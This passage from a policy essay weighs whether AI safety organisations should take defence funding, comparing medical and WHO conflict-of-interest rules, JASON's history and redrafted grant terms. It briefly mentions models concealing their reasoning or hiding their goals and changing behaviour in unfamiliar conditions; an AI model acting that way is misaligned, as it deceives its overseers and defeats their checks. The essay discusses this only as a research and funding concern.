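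AI researchers would struggle to write equivalents of the seven categories of experiment. A paper on how a model conceals its reasoning could help one developer prevent concealment and another train a model to conceal its reasoning better. There is no accepted threshold for when such a finding is too dangerous to publish. Biologists have much more experience with these decisions, and the board still split 12 to 6. In AI, a defence funder with the right to withhold "hazardous" findings would in practice decide for itself which findings were hazardous.

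The source of the danger also differs. Fouchier and Kawaoka created new viruses, so stopping their experiments would have prevented the hazard. An AI safety team usually finds a fault in a model that people already use. Stopping the research would leave the fault in place, while reporting it often allows the developer to repair it. The case for forbidding the work is therefore weaker in AI, and the case for briefly delaying publication is often stronger.

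Some research belongs to both biology and AI safety. The 2026 policy doesn't prohibit purely computational work, even if it designs new biological agents, unless a country, institution or person of concern is involved. A team could therefore test whether an AI model can design a dangerous virus, but the biology rules would apply if the team proposed to make one. Under the policy, the White House science office is to convene a group to monitor AI in the life sciences (Nextgov, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026). If that group defines which results are hazardous, AI safety researchers could get their first official criteria from biologists.

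## Would conflict-of-interest rules from other sciences catch a defence funder?

Biology's rules mostly deal with dangerous experiments, while medicine also has rules about money that could bias findings. An AI safety body looking for a conflict-of-interest policy might well borrow one of these, though most would miss much of a defence funder's influence because the people who wrote them were worried about companies.

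Suppose the non-profit accepts the hypothetical $3 million a year, along with the early access, the say in hiring and the two committee seats. The agency also pays the lead researcher $15,000 a year to sit on one of its advisory panels, and she owns $6,000 of shares in a listed software company whose model she tests. The shares are probably her least serious conflict of interest. She would gain $600 if they rose by 10%, but several of her colleagues could lose their jobs if the agency stopped its funding.

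### What American health researchers must declare

The American rule for health research dates from 1995, and the government tightened it in 2011. The current text is Subpart F of 42 CFR Part 50, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. It applies only to research that the Public Health Service pays for, mostly through NIH, so it wouldn't govern a defence grant. But a safety body could copy it, and the procedure is fairly strict:

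1. By the time of the grant application, each researcher tells their institution about any "significant financial interest" related to their job. This includes the interests of a spouse or dependent child. Researchers update the list every year, and within 30 days of acquiring a new interest.
2. An official at the institution decides whether the interest could "directly and significantly affect" the design, conduct or reporting of the research.
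3. If it could, the institution needs a plan before it spends any of the grant. It might appoint an independent monitor, change the study, replace the researcher or have them sell their shares.
4. The institution reports the conflict to the funder. If the conflict involves a senior member of the project, the institution also gives the public the details, either on a website or within five business days of a request.

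If a researcher fails to declare a conflict in time, the institution must review the work for bias and tell the funder if it finds any.

The lead researcher's shares would go through this procedure, because the threshold for a listed company is $5,000 in shares and payments combined. Her $15,000 panel fee wouldn't, because the rule exempts income from sitting on a government agency's advisory committees and review panels. It also exempts fees for lectures and teaching that a government agency sponsors, and travel it pays for.

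The $3 million goes to her employer, so it isn't her personal interest. Her salary is exempt too, even if the agency's grant pays all of it. She would therefore declare the software company but not the agency.

The rule does cover some government money. If the agency paid her $15,000 as a private consultant, she would probably have to declare it, because the exemptions mention only panels, lectures and teaching. A foreign defence ministry might also be treated less favourably than an American one. The University of Arizona's *Significant Financial Interest* limits the travel exemption to agencies "of the United States", so a researcher there would have to declare a flight the British defence ministry paid for. The federal text doesn't include those words, and other universities may interpret it differently.

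### Why the rule stops at personal finances

The exemption for government fees was deliberate. The 1995 version of the rule exempted lecture and panel fees from any "public or nonprofit" body. In 2011 the health department, HHS, narrowed the exemption so that fees from many non-profits now count, but kept it for government agencies and universities.

HHS's *Responsibility of Applicants for Promoting Objectivity in Research* (2011), which explains the revision, shows that the department was worried about researchers' ties to industry. Industry paid for 57% of American biomedical research in 2003. The share of academic researchers with industry relationships was 28% in a 1996 survey and 52.8% in a 2007 survey. The press had also reported alleged bias among researchers with federal grants. Nothing comparable had happened with government lecture fees, so it is understandable that HHS left them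 exempt.

A few members of the public wanted the rule to cover non-financial conflicts too, which would have brought it closer to the problems of defence funding. HHS agreed that these conflicts can influence science, but considered financial conflicts more urgent and pointed out that its legal authority refers specifically to financial ones.

Another commenter proposed barring grant recipients from signing agreements that stop a researcher from speaking or publishing against a company's commercial interest. HHS replied that this was beyond the scope of its conflict-of-interest rule. The ban would have applied only to agreements with companies, so it would still have allowed a defence contract that required an official's permission to publish.

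Some commenters also objected that too little research showed that financial conflicts had harmed federally funded science. HHS admitted that the evidence was limited, but replied that the rule was meant to prevent bias and didn't need to wait for proof. The same argument works for defence money in AI safety, where nobody has measured the effect either. However, it only justifies precautions that impose little burden, because the same reasoning could otherwise be used to defend almost any restriction.

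The health rule excludes federal agencies, so it would not cover a government institute such as CAISI. CAISI's staff come under criminal statutes and the Ethics in Government Act instead, which would apply to an employee with shares in an AI company. But these laws are no more help than the health rule when the pressure comes from another part of the government.

### The form that would name the agency

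Many medical journals use a disclosure form from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, on which authors list all support for the paper and other grants and payments from recent years. The committee also recommends that authors describe the sponsor's role in designing the study, analysing the data, writing the paper and deciding to publish it.

The medical disclosure rule doesn't exempt government money, so the lead researcher would have to name the agency in any paper from the grant. If the agency's committee members had suggested which attacks to test, she should mention that too. Of all the medical rules, this is the easiest for an AI safety body to adopt, because it takes about an hour per paper and doesn't require anyone to refuse money.

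A reader of the disclosure form would learn that the agency had paid for the paper, but probably not that it supplied a quarter of the non-profit's budget or had helped to choose the staff. If the committee had voted down a more awkward project, readers wouldn't learn of it from a form, because there would be no paper to file one with.

An AI safety non-profit could fill part of this gap by publishing the share of its budget that comes from each funder. Readers could then see who funds it and judge how easily it could do without any one of them. This wouldn't work for an intelligence agency that insists on anonymity, though the non-profit could reasonably decline the grant for that reason.

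### Cochrane's limits on sponsors

Cochrane, the medical-evidence network that reviewed the effects of industry sponsorship, goes further and refuses some money. Its members argued about this for a year before agreeing on a policy in 2004. Some opposed the restrictions, but a co-chair of its steering group said that members overwhelmingly wanted a "clear separation" between producing reviews and commercial sponsorship (Lenzer, 2004, *New Cochrane policy tightens limits on industry funding*).

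*Cochrane Conflict of Interest Policy for Cochrane Library Content* (Macbeth, Webster and colleagues, 2020) bars companies with a financial interest in a review's topic from funding the review. Its definition of such companies isn't meant to include government departments, a point Cochrane (2023) repeated in a set of worked examples. Cochrane's *Conflict of interest policy* (2025), which applies to its groups and boards, also allows government money. A defence ministry could therefore pay for a Cochrane review of treatments for blast injuries, even if it had already spent heavily on one of the treatments.

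However, another part of the 2020 policy applies to every funder. No funder may interfere with the "design, conduct, or publication" of a review, and the review must declare its funders and explain their role. This is the closest any of these rules comes to covering the hypothetical offer, and it would affect each of the agency's requests differently:

- **Early sight of findings** would be acceptable if the agency could only read them, but a right to delay or block publication would clearly count as interference.
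- **A say in hiring** is harder to classify. Rejecting a researcher changes who conducts the work, though the policy doesn't mention staff.
- **Two committee seats** might be acceptable if the committee only chose topics, because the policy protects how a review is done and doesn't mention who chose its subject. They wouldn't be if the committee also approved methods.

So the agency could influence the non-profit's agenda considerably without breaking Cochrane's rule. This matters less for Cochrane than it would for a safety body, because if one funder won't pay for a review of a drug, someone else can usually do it from published trials. An AI evaluator may be one of very few with access to the model.

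### Payments to an institution

Cochrane also has a sensible rule for money paid to a researcher's employer. If the money comes from a company with a financial interest, the researcher must declare it. If the researcher can access or control the money, Cochrane treats it like a payment to them personally. Otherwise it doesn't count as a conflict. There is no minimum sum.

This rule applies only to companies, but it would restrict authorship if a safety body extended it to defence funders. The lead researcher runs the project and presumably controls its budget, so the $3 million would count as hers. Under Cochrane's other rules, she then couldn't be the first or last author of a report, the two most prominent positions. At least two-thirds of the authors would also have to be free of such conflicts, so on a team of six, no more than two could control any of the agency's money.

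Applying that rule literally would be absurd for most research groups, because the person who wins a grant normally leads the work. Cochrane can insist on it because its authors mostly summarise trials that other people have run. A safety body could keep the rule for reports that compare or certify systems, where impartiality matters most, and let grant holders lead other work.

Macbeth and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of clinical study. In an "industry-supported" study, a company provides money or materials, but independent researchers keep complete control of the design, analysis and reporting. In an "industry-controlled" study, the company decides at least part of the design and controls the analysis and reporting. Researchers from a supported study can be the first or last author of a Cochrane review on the same topic, but researchers from a controlled study can't be if their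 study is eligible for the review.

The same distinction would be useful for defence-funded AI research. A buyer who sees "funded by the defence department" on an evaluation doesn't know whether the department only paid for it or also decided what would count as a failure. A short label stating who controlled the work would make this clear.

Cochrane also has a rule for a non-financial conflict of interest. Review authors who worked on a trial can't decide whether it belongs in the review, extract its data or judge its quality. By the same logic, an officer on loan from the agency shouldn't grade a planning model they helped to build, even if nobody doubts their honesty.

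### The World Health Organization and the arms industry

The World Health Organization (WHO) is the only body here with a rule specifically about weapons. The World Health Assembly's *Framework of engagement with non-State actors* (2016) rules out any engagement with the arms industry, as it does with the tobacco industry. WHO's *Tobacco/Arms Related Disclosure Statement for Non-State Actors* defines the arms industry as anyone who makes, sells or distributes arms, and their affiliates. Universities are among the organisations that must complete the statement.

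The framework also deals with institutional conflicts of interest, which the American health rule doesn't. It defines these as situations where an outside body's conflicting interest could pull WHO away from its main purpose and make its work less independent or objective, or where people could reasonably think this had happened. A conflict can exist under this definition even if nobody has gained personally or changed a finding.

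But the framework covers only non-state actors: non-governmental organisations, private companies, philanthropic foundations and academic institutions. A state-owned arms manufacturer counts as a private company if it behaves like one. A defence ministry belongs to none of these groups, so the framework would prevent WHO from working with an arms manufacturer but not with the ministry that buys its weapons.

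WHO has a good reason to leave states out of its definition of an institutional conflict. It belongs to its member states, and they run it, so it can't treat them as outsiders whose influence it must keep out. The same is true of a state AI institute and its government, but not of a non-profit evaluator or a university group, either of which could extend WHO's definition to cover states.

The hypothetical offer would do badly under such a rule. WHO considers one body to be "at arm's length" from another if it is independent, takes no instructions, and is clearly neither influenced nor reasonably perceived to be influenced by the other. A non-profit with two agency officials on its steering committee could perhaps show that it took no instructions, but it would find it much harder to show that it could not reasonably be perceived as influenced.

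WHO also looks at influence through "financing, participation in decision making or otherwise" when it decides whether a supposedly independent body is part of the private sector. If other AI safety bodies used this test on each other, they might treat the non-profit differently for accepting the agency's seats, for example when choosing a partner for a joint evaluation.

WHO's rules on seconded staff have a similar gap. WHO accepts no secondments from private companies. For secondees from non-governmental organisations, foundations and universities, the World Health Assembly asked for criteria that would keep them out of managerial and sensitive posts and limit each stay to two years. The rules don't mention secondees from governments, although a defence secondee could raise the same concerns.

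### The same offer from a company

These rules treat the two kinds of funder differently, most clearly when a company makes the same offer as the agency, including the panel fee.

| Rule | If a company made the offer | If a defence agency made it |
|---|---|---|
| US health research rule | The researcher declares the panel fee; the grant to her employer doesn't count | Neither counts |
| Medical journals' form | Authors name the company and its role | Authors name the agency and its role |
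| Cochrane | Refused, if the company has a financial interest in the topic | Allowed, if the agency doesn't interfere and authors explain its role |
| WHO | Refused, if the company makes arms; otherwise WHO checks the company and the risks | Outside the framework |

Treating government money more leniently makes sense for most science. A research council doesn't sell anything and has little to gain from a particular result. If every public grant counted as a conflict of interest, hardly any academic would be free of one, and readers would learn little from the declarations.

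Unlike a research council, a defence agency may have chosen a model, announced it and trained people to use it before the evaluation starts. It then has a stake in the findings much like a company's, even though it makes no profit. An office that funds basic research and buys nothing has a weaker stake.

A better test would therefore be whether the funder has a stake in the result, whatever kind of organisation it is. The survey of public health trials weakly supports this, since the type of government agency seemed to matter there too. This test is harder to apply than a list of companies, because someone has to find out what the agency plans to buy, and the agency may not want to disclose it.

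### Keeping the sponsor away, or keeping it close

Declaring a conflict of interest does not remove it, but an organisation can also arrange its funding so that no sponsor has much control over the work. The Health Effects Institute, founded in 1980 to study the health effects of vehicle emissions, gets its core funding from the US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers. Sponsors can suggest topics, but independent scientists select the studies, and a separate committee reviews the results before the institute publishes them.

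The arrangement works partly because the sponsors have opposing interests. The regulator may want to tighten emissions limits and the manufacturers may have to pay to meet them, so each has a reason to object if the other seems to be influencing the science. Each can also use the findings in an argument with the other.

AI Forge also has several funders and partners, but they have less reason to monitor one another. Defence agencies want to use advanced AI models and the companies want to sell them, which may partly explain why they could agree on a list of research problems at a workshop. A closer equivalent would pair a defence funder with an organisation that would welcome unfavourable findings about the model, such as a regulator or a philanthropy worried about military AI. It might be hard to get either of them to sign.

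The American defence establishment also uses the opposite approach, relying on federally funded research centres that non-profits or universities run mainly for the government and that work closely with their sponsors. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute is an example. The Pentagon wanted only centres with such close ties to manage JASON, and gave the need for unbiased work as its reason.

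The Pentagon's main concern here is that a contractor with other customers might recommend a product because it also works for the product's manufacturer. The federal procurement rules on organisational conflicts of interest, which HHS distinguished from its own rule on researchers, deal mainly with problems like this. A centre that works almost entirely for the government has fewer ties to manufacturers, but someone worried about a funder's influence would see its reliance on one customer as a risk.

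This kind of independence is useful to an official choosing between two companies' models, but much less useful to a member of the public who wants to know whether the Pentagon was right to adopt either. A safety body that advertises its independence should say whom it is independent of, because a centre like this could truthfully claim to be free of commercial influence while depending on the defence department for nearly all its income.

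### A proposal to treat military money like industry money

Critics of autonomous weapons have made the most direct attempt in AI to close the gap. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argued that such weapons make it politically easier to go to war because fewer of the attacker's soldiers die. They also expected that, as militaries came to depend on AI, governments would restrict what civilian researchers could publish and whom they could work with.

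Among other things, they recommend that universities treat military funding as many already treat industry funding. Universities would train researchers in ethics, have administrators oversee the money, and set clear rules about which military projects are acceptable and which endanger academic independence. They also want universities and companies to declare publicly how much they are willing to collaborate on research related to autonomous weapons.

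They don't ask universities to give up military money. They think defence-funded research isn't a major threat to academic freedom if its military benefit is diffuse or it has nothing to do with combat. Most AI safety research would probably fit that description, so a university that followed their advice might examine a drone project closely and approve a safety evaluation with little scrutiny. Yet the evaluation's contract could restrict publication more than the drone project's, and the military could use the findings to decide whether to use a system at all.

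Simmons-Edler and colleagues call the measure "simple to implement". The principle is simple, but the effect depends on which industry rules a university copies. A university that extended the American health rule word for word still wouldn't require the lead researcher to declare her panel fee or the $3 million. To cover both, it would have to remove the exemption for government fees and count grants that a researcher controls, as Cochrane does for company money. It would also need something like WHO's definition to cover its own dependence on the funder.

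That would create a lot of work at a university with as much defence money as Carnegie Mellon. It would also be awkward, because the office reviewing each grant would belong to an institution that badly wants the money. WHO has tried to deal with a similar problem by having a specialised unit assess the risks of each outside partner, but the unit that wants to work with the partner usually makes the final decision.

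A small non-profit would have less to review, but also fewer staff to review it. In 2010, HHS proposed applying its conflict-of-interest rule to small companies' first-stage research grants, but dropped this from the final version because the burden would have been disproportionate. The average company in the programme had about 20 employees. A safety organisation of that size could reasonably skip most of the procedure but still name its funders in every report and explain what each was allowed to decide.

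## Should an AI safety body accept the money, and on what terms?

Conflict-of-interest rules permit most defence funding, so the decision usually falls to the AI safety body. Many bodies could reasonably accept the money if they kept control of publication and staffing and could afford to lose the funding later. But people who work on AI safety disagree sharply about whether it is right to help a military at all, a question that contract terms can't settle.

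### Why a safety body might accept

Armed forces are already using advanced AI models. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to use technology from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, in classified settings, according to To Vima's *ΗΠΑ* (2026), a Greek newspaper report. The Pentagon's AI strategy has seven priority projects, and the Department of War's *Release of the War Department's AI Acceleration Strategy* lists AI-powered swarms and "battle management agents" among their aims. The strategy memo (Department of War, 2026) gave the projects six months to reach a first demonstration by their intended users.

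Oversight of large AI contractors is coming after their models were put into use. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reported in October that senators from both parties wanted new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for these contractors.

Defenders of AICRAFT, DARPA's two-week trial for alignment researchers, relied heavily on the argument that if alignment researchers refuse military money, the Pentagon will build the same systems with whoever is left, and the systems will be less safe. They also argued that the armed forces need alignment more than companies do, because they can't field a system that hides its goals or changes its behaviour in unfamiliar conditions.

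The amount of money available is another attraction. *The implicated scientist* (Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, 2026), which opposes military funding, cites an estimate that the potential value of the Pentagon's AI-related spending rose from $269 million in 2022 to $4.3 billion in 2023. However, little of the Pentagon's money goes to safety research. AI Forge's $40 million is about 2% of the $1.8 billion that funders outside government may give to AI safety in 2026. The Pentagon's big university grants are also hard to win. Of the 451 teams that submitted outlines for this year's round, 20 won, in fields that include quantum optics and hypersonic flight, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Picks 20 University Teams for $150M MURI Awards*.

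A body that works with the military can also learn about threats that outsiders never hear of, and sometimes change what the military does. POGO's *JASON and the Bureaucrats* describes a defence programme that Congress ended soon after JASON, a scientific advisory group, looked into it. Ending it saved at least tens of millions of dollars, far more than JASON cost that year.

Finally, some researchers simply want to help defend their country. Even Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who want strict limits on autonomous weapons, concede that developing them could become necessary if an aggressive power built some that nobody could otherwise counter. (They don't think this is bound to happen.)

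### Why it might refuse

Mordechai Rorvig, who describes himself as strongly anti-war, objected to AICRAFT's organisers even advertising on an AI safety forum. He compared them to a petrochemical company recruiting at an environmental conference for greener oil extraction. In his view, militaries are about the worst actors when it comes to misuse, so an AI system that faithfully serves one is still dangerous. He wanted AI systems to have firm moral principles too, such as a commitment to peace and lawful behaviour.

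A defender replied that this was a wish and not a technical proposal. The reply is fair, but it doesn't address the worry that safety research makes weapons more usable. Suppose a commander sends a drone swarm on only ten missions a year because it attacks the wrong target on 5% of them. Researchers cut the error rate to 1%, and the commander now trusts the swarm with a hundred missions a year. Each mission is a fifth as likely to hit the wrong target, but the expected number of wrong attacks has doubled, from 0.5 to 1 a year. Simmons-Edler and colleagues similarly argue that fewer deaths in each war may not help if there are more wars.

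The research could easily have had the opposite effect. If the commander would have sent the swarm on a hundred missions regardless, the research would have prevented four wrong attacks a year. So a safety body needs some idea of whether its client is limiting its use of a system because of the fault the body has been asked to fix.

Military funding could also narrow what "safety" means. According to Black Engineer's *All AI News and AI Intelligence*, AI Forge is meant to produce AI that is more reliable and predictable, "understandable to its operators", and secure in contested environments. These qualities are worth having, but they mainly concern the people using the system. Civilians who live near a target need other protections as well.

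Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies and safety organisations have already weakened the meaning of "safety". Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. In older safety-critical fields such as nuclear power, society first decides how much risk to tolerate in a particular use, and engineers then have to show that the system stays within that limit. AI evaluators often test a model's general capabilities without such a limit, so an official could approve a system that has only a "veneer of safety".

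Standard "safety integrity levels" illustrate the older approach. The lowest level allows a safety function to fail up to 10% of the times it is needed, and the highest no more than 0.01%. To show with 95% confidence that a system meets these limits, a team would need about 30 tests in a row without a failure for the lowest level and about 30,000 for the highest (author's calculation, assuming the tests are independent and resemble real use). A model could therefore get a perfect score on a 500-question benchmark and still be far from proven safe for a task where lives depend on it.

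This is a serious criticism of how safety bodies test, but it doesn't mean they should refuse to test for the military. Khlaaf and West want military AI to meet established defence standards, and somebody has to test whether it does. Their argument counts most against a body that would give a model general approval without asking what the military will use it for.

Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia object to the funding relationship itself because, they argue, even basic research with military funding makes ties between universities and the military seem normal and helps knowledge and people move into weapons development. They recommend civilian government grants, trustworthy philanthropies and even crowdfunding instead. They say researchers who can't avoid military money should examine how their work serves military agendas and look for ways to "sabotage" those agendas collectively. A safety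 body couldn't honestly sign a contract with that intention, so if it agrees with them, it should turn down the money.

Military funding can also reduce foreign trust in a safety body. In 2018, AI researchers from 30 countries signed an open letter against a new department at KAIST, a South Korean university, that combined academic and military research. Chinese or European developers might likewise be reluctant to let a safety body funded by the Pentagon test their models. Nobody seems to have measured this effect, and some foreign partners may not care. The loss of trust would matter most to a body that hopes to help rival governments agree on safety rules, because each government would have to believe the body's test results.

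### Does refusing change what the military builds?

Past refusals suggest that when one company turns down military work, the main effect is to change who does it. Anthropic's models were among the few available in classified settings until the company's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026. OpenAI had a deal within hours of the government's ban on Anthropic, according to a news report shared in *OpenAI from Non-profit to deal with the U.S. Department of War* (Nick, 2026). About two months later, the Pentagon had agreements with seven companies. To Vima reported that many of them have said their tools won't be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Anthropic's stand may have made such promises more common, but a public statement is weaker than a contract term.

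Google's history is similar. After its employees protested in 2018, the company did not renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia credit the protest with slowing Google's move towards the military, but it did not stop the project. Palantir became the main contractor for Maven's successor, as Widder and colleagues note, and Google, after a delay of several years, is now one of the seven companies.

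A safety evaluator's refusal would have a different effect from a model supplier's, because the evaluator only provides advice. The Pentagon can deploy a model without outside testing, so refusing is unlikely to delay anything. But there are few good evaluators, so the Pentagon might not find another to do the tests. Refusal would have more influence if the Pentagon needed outside approval to use a system, or if most of the field refused together.

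The defenders of AICRAFT have the better argument on this question, but they are less convincing about the Pentagon's incentives. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in his January 2026 memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* found the same trade-off in a strategy for putting AI agents on warships and with Marine Corps units.

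Soldiers surely want systems that work, but their leaders have decided to accept some misalignment in exchange for speed. A safety body could therefore find a serious fault, be told there is no time to fix it, and need someone else to tell. In POGO's example, Congress ended the programme, and the Pentagon might well have continued it otherwise. A safety body that works with the military has a much better chance of changing it if the body can also report its findings to others.

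### Does the basic research label settle the moral question?

AICRAFT's defenders also pointed to its 6.1 label, the Pentagon's category for basic research. They argued that anyone who objected to such work on moral grounds would have to object to all basic research on alignment.

Refusing military funding doesn't stop the military from using published research. If a team publishes a method for detecting deception in a model, the Pentagon can read the paper whether DARPA or a philanthropist paid for it. A researcher who worries only about military use would therefore have to stop publishing.

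But someone who objects to working for the military still has reason to object, despite the label. AICRAFT's organisers wanted it to lead to more government investment, so a participant would be helping to build a relationship with the military even if the pilot itself had no military use. Widder and colleagues think labels like this give researchers "moral wiggle room". Their example from Carnegie Mellon is Crusher, an autonomous tactical vehicle that counted as "non-weapons" research because the university hadn't mounted a weapon on it.

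A researcher deciding whether to take 6.1 money would learn more by asking who chose the question, whether the results will be public and what the funder hopes to pay for next. Someone who believes it is wrong to help any military should refuse regardless of the answers. An organisation whose staff disagree could take the grant and let individuals opt out of the project without harm to their careers. This option matters most for doctoral students, who depend on a supervisor and sometimes on a visa.

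### The answer depends on who is asked

A university group can usually accept a basic research grant if it has an unconditional right to publish. Other researchers can check much of the group's work, and refusing the grant wouldn't free the group from the university's other ties to the Pentagon. In October 2026, *Pentagon threatens universities that have ties to 'foreign entities of concern'* (Harper, 2026) reported that more audits of universities' foreign partnerships might follow those the Pentagon had already ordered.

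A non-profit evaluator should be more reluctant to take military money. People rely on its verdicts because they can't repeat its tests, and in 2026 it has a better chance than most of finding philanthropic funding. It could still accept defence money to develop test methods, or to study how models behave with poor connections and incomplete data. It should be most reluctant to let an agency pay for a public verdict on a model the agency is about to buy. If it does accept such work, another funder should share the cost.

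A state institute can't refuse its own government, so its staff need safeguards for their findings. When the British institute announced its partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory in February 2025, Heidy Khlaaf welcomed the prospect of an investigation into the risks of military AI. But she warned that superficial checks could give these systems a "clean chit" before they were ready, and she wanted independent evaluation insulated from partnerships with industry. A legal duty to publish at least a summary of each evaluation would help, as would a right to report serious faults directly to a parliamentary committee.

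### Redrafting the offer

Wiblin, commenting on Anthropic's dispute, argued that it matters how and on what terms a government gets involved in AI, as well as whether it does. The terms of a grant matter too. Suppose the offer now goes to a British non-profit with an annual budget of £10 million, £2 million of which would come from a defence agency. The agency wants to see findings 30 days before publication, with a right to withhold them, to approve all hires, and to hold two of the seven seats on the steering committee. The non-profit should refuse these terms as written, but it could offer others that serve the agency's legitimate purposes.

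| The agency's terms | Redraft | Refuse if |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days' early sight, with a right to withhold | 30 days to comment on a finished draft, and one extension of up to 60 days for a specific weakness if an outside expert agrees | The agency can withhold unclassified findings indefinitely |
| Approval of all hires | Security clearance only for a separate team that handles secret material | The agency can reject or remove people who don't need access to its secrets |
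| Two of seven committee seats | Two observers, who leave before votes and for any discussion of systems the agency uses or may buy | The agency gets a vote or veto on whether to test those systems |
| £2 million a year, with no terms for ending it | A published contract, six months' notice and a cap on the agency's share | The non-profit couldn't survive a year without the money |

### Early sight without a veto

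A warning period serves the agency's legitimate purposes, but a right to withhold would also let it block a report that was merely embarrassing. Under the redraft, the 30 days begin only when the analysis is complete, so the agency's comments can't influence it. The agency comments in writing, and the non-profit decides what to change and can publish on day 31 without asking permission. An extension would cover only the details needed to exploit the weakness. The non-profit could still announce on day 31 that the model had failed, and could contact the developer directly at any time. If the government formally classifies something, the non-profit has to obey the law, but the contract should let it disclose that it is holding back a result.

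Time-limited review has a good record at Carnegie Mellon, which still attracts plenty of defence money. The precedent for an outside referee is weaker. Cryptographers could get a second opinion on the NSA's advice from a committee, but there is little evidence of how well this worked. The non-profit could also give a trusted outsider a dated copy of each draft before the agency sees it, so that any later investigator could find out what changed. This appears to be untested, but it would cost almost nothing.

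### A separate cleared team

If the agency could approve all hires, it would have some control over everyone who does the work while paying for a fifth of it. Its legitimate concern is protecting its secrets, which most of the staff would never see.

The non-profit could instead set up a team of perhaps five people with security clearances. It would choose the members, and the government would decide only whether to clear each one. Anyone refused clearance would keep their job and work on something else. The team could examine how the military uses a model, but the non-profit's public reports would have to be based on evidence that colleagues without clearance could inspect.

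JASON divided the decision about membership in much this way. One of its members told Physics Today in 2002 that candidates had to be distinguished researchers who could also get security clearances, and that JASON judged whether they were distinguished enough. The Pentagon chooses most of its other scientific advisers itself, often from the defence industry, according to *JASON past present and future*. FAS pointed out in 2020 that nobody could skew JASON's studies by appointing political allies, which it thought the administration had recently done with another defence board.

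JASON is a less encouraging example on secrecy, since at least half of its studies were classified. The non-profit could guard against this by limiting classified work to, say, a tenth of its staff time. There is little evidence on whether a small organisation can keep a security-cleared team separate from its other staff. If the non-profit can't afford a second office and computer network, it should probably leave classified work to someone else.

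### Observers instead of voters

The agency's members could become observers, who can advise the committee on battlefield conditions but not vote. The five independents would then make every decision, and each one's vote would change the outcome in 6 of the 16 combinations of the others' votes, or 37.5%, up from 25% in the earlier voting example.

Observers can still influence a committee that is worried about its budget, so they should leave before it votes. They should also receive papers only for the items they attend, because the full set could include early findings and job applications. If the committee needs more military expertise, the non-profit could appoint a retired officer of its own choosing with no financial ties to the agency.

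The Health Effects Institute has long let its sponsors advise on research but not choose it, though an AI safety non-profit would lack the institute's balance of sponsors with opposing interests. No one appears to have tested whether observer seats reduce a funder's influence or only make it less visible.

If the agency insisted on a vote, the non-profit might reasonably concede one seat, as long as its holder took no part in decisions about the agency's own systems. Alongside six independent members, the agency's vote would decide the outcome about 31% of the time, the same as any other member's. This would be worse than having observers, but not bad enough to justify turning down £2 million.

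### A funder the non-profit can afford to lose

Under the exit-capacity rule, the non-profit would need £2 million in reserves, or 2.4 months of spending, to operate for a year without the agency's money. With six months' notice, it would need £1 million.

The same rule caps the share that the non-profit can safely accept from any one funder. The cap is its reserves, in months of spending, divided by the number of months it would take to replace the money. With three months of reserves and a year to find a new funder, the cap is 3 ÷ 12 = 25%, so the agency's 20% is acceptable. With two months of reserves, the cap falls to about 17% and the offer is slightly too large. A fixed cap of 20% would be too strict for a body with large reserves and too lax for one with hardly any, though it would be simpler.

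An AI safety body should count funders that might leave together as one. Defence money made up only 40% of JASON's budget in 2002, according to figures from the Nautilus Institute, but losing the defence contract put far more of the budget at risk because other agencies paid through it. If the British non-profit also gets £1.5 million from a civilian ministry, it should ask whether a minister could stop both payments. If so, the combined share is 35%, and the non-profit would need 4.2 months of reserves.

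The notice period should also apply when a funder decides not to renew. Two days before JASON's long-term contract expired in 2019, the Pentagon announced that it wouldn't award a new one. FAS quoted an official who didn't know the reason, and the office responsible refused to discuss it. The Pentagon offered to pay for a single study instead, without the arrangement that had let other agencies commission work. Six months' warning would have given JASON's other customers time to find another way to pay.

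The arithmetic behind caps and reserves is simple, but there seems to be no study of whether organisations that follow such rules, or that publish their contracts, resist pressure better. A director can still give in to pressure over the phone when the contract is public, but readers would at least know what powers the funder had, even if the agency had blacked out a few technical details.

The non-profit should negotiate the right to publish before any other term. If the agency later pressures the committee or objects to a researcher, the non-profit can say so publicly only if its contract allows it. If the agency insists on a right to withhold unclassified findings, the non-profit should decline the £2 million, even if the agency accepts every other change.
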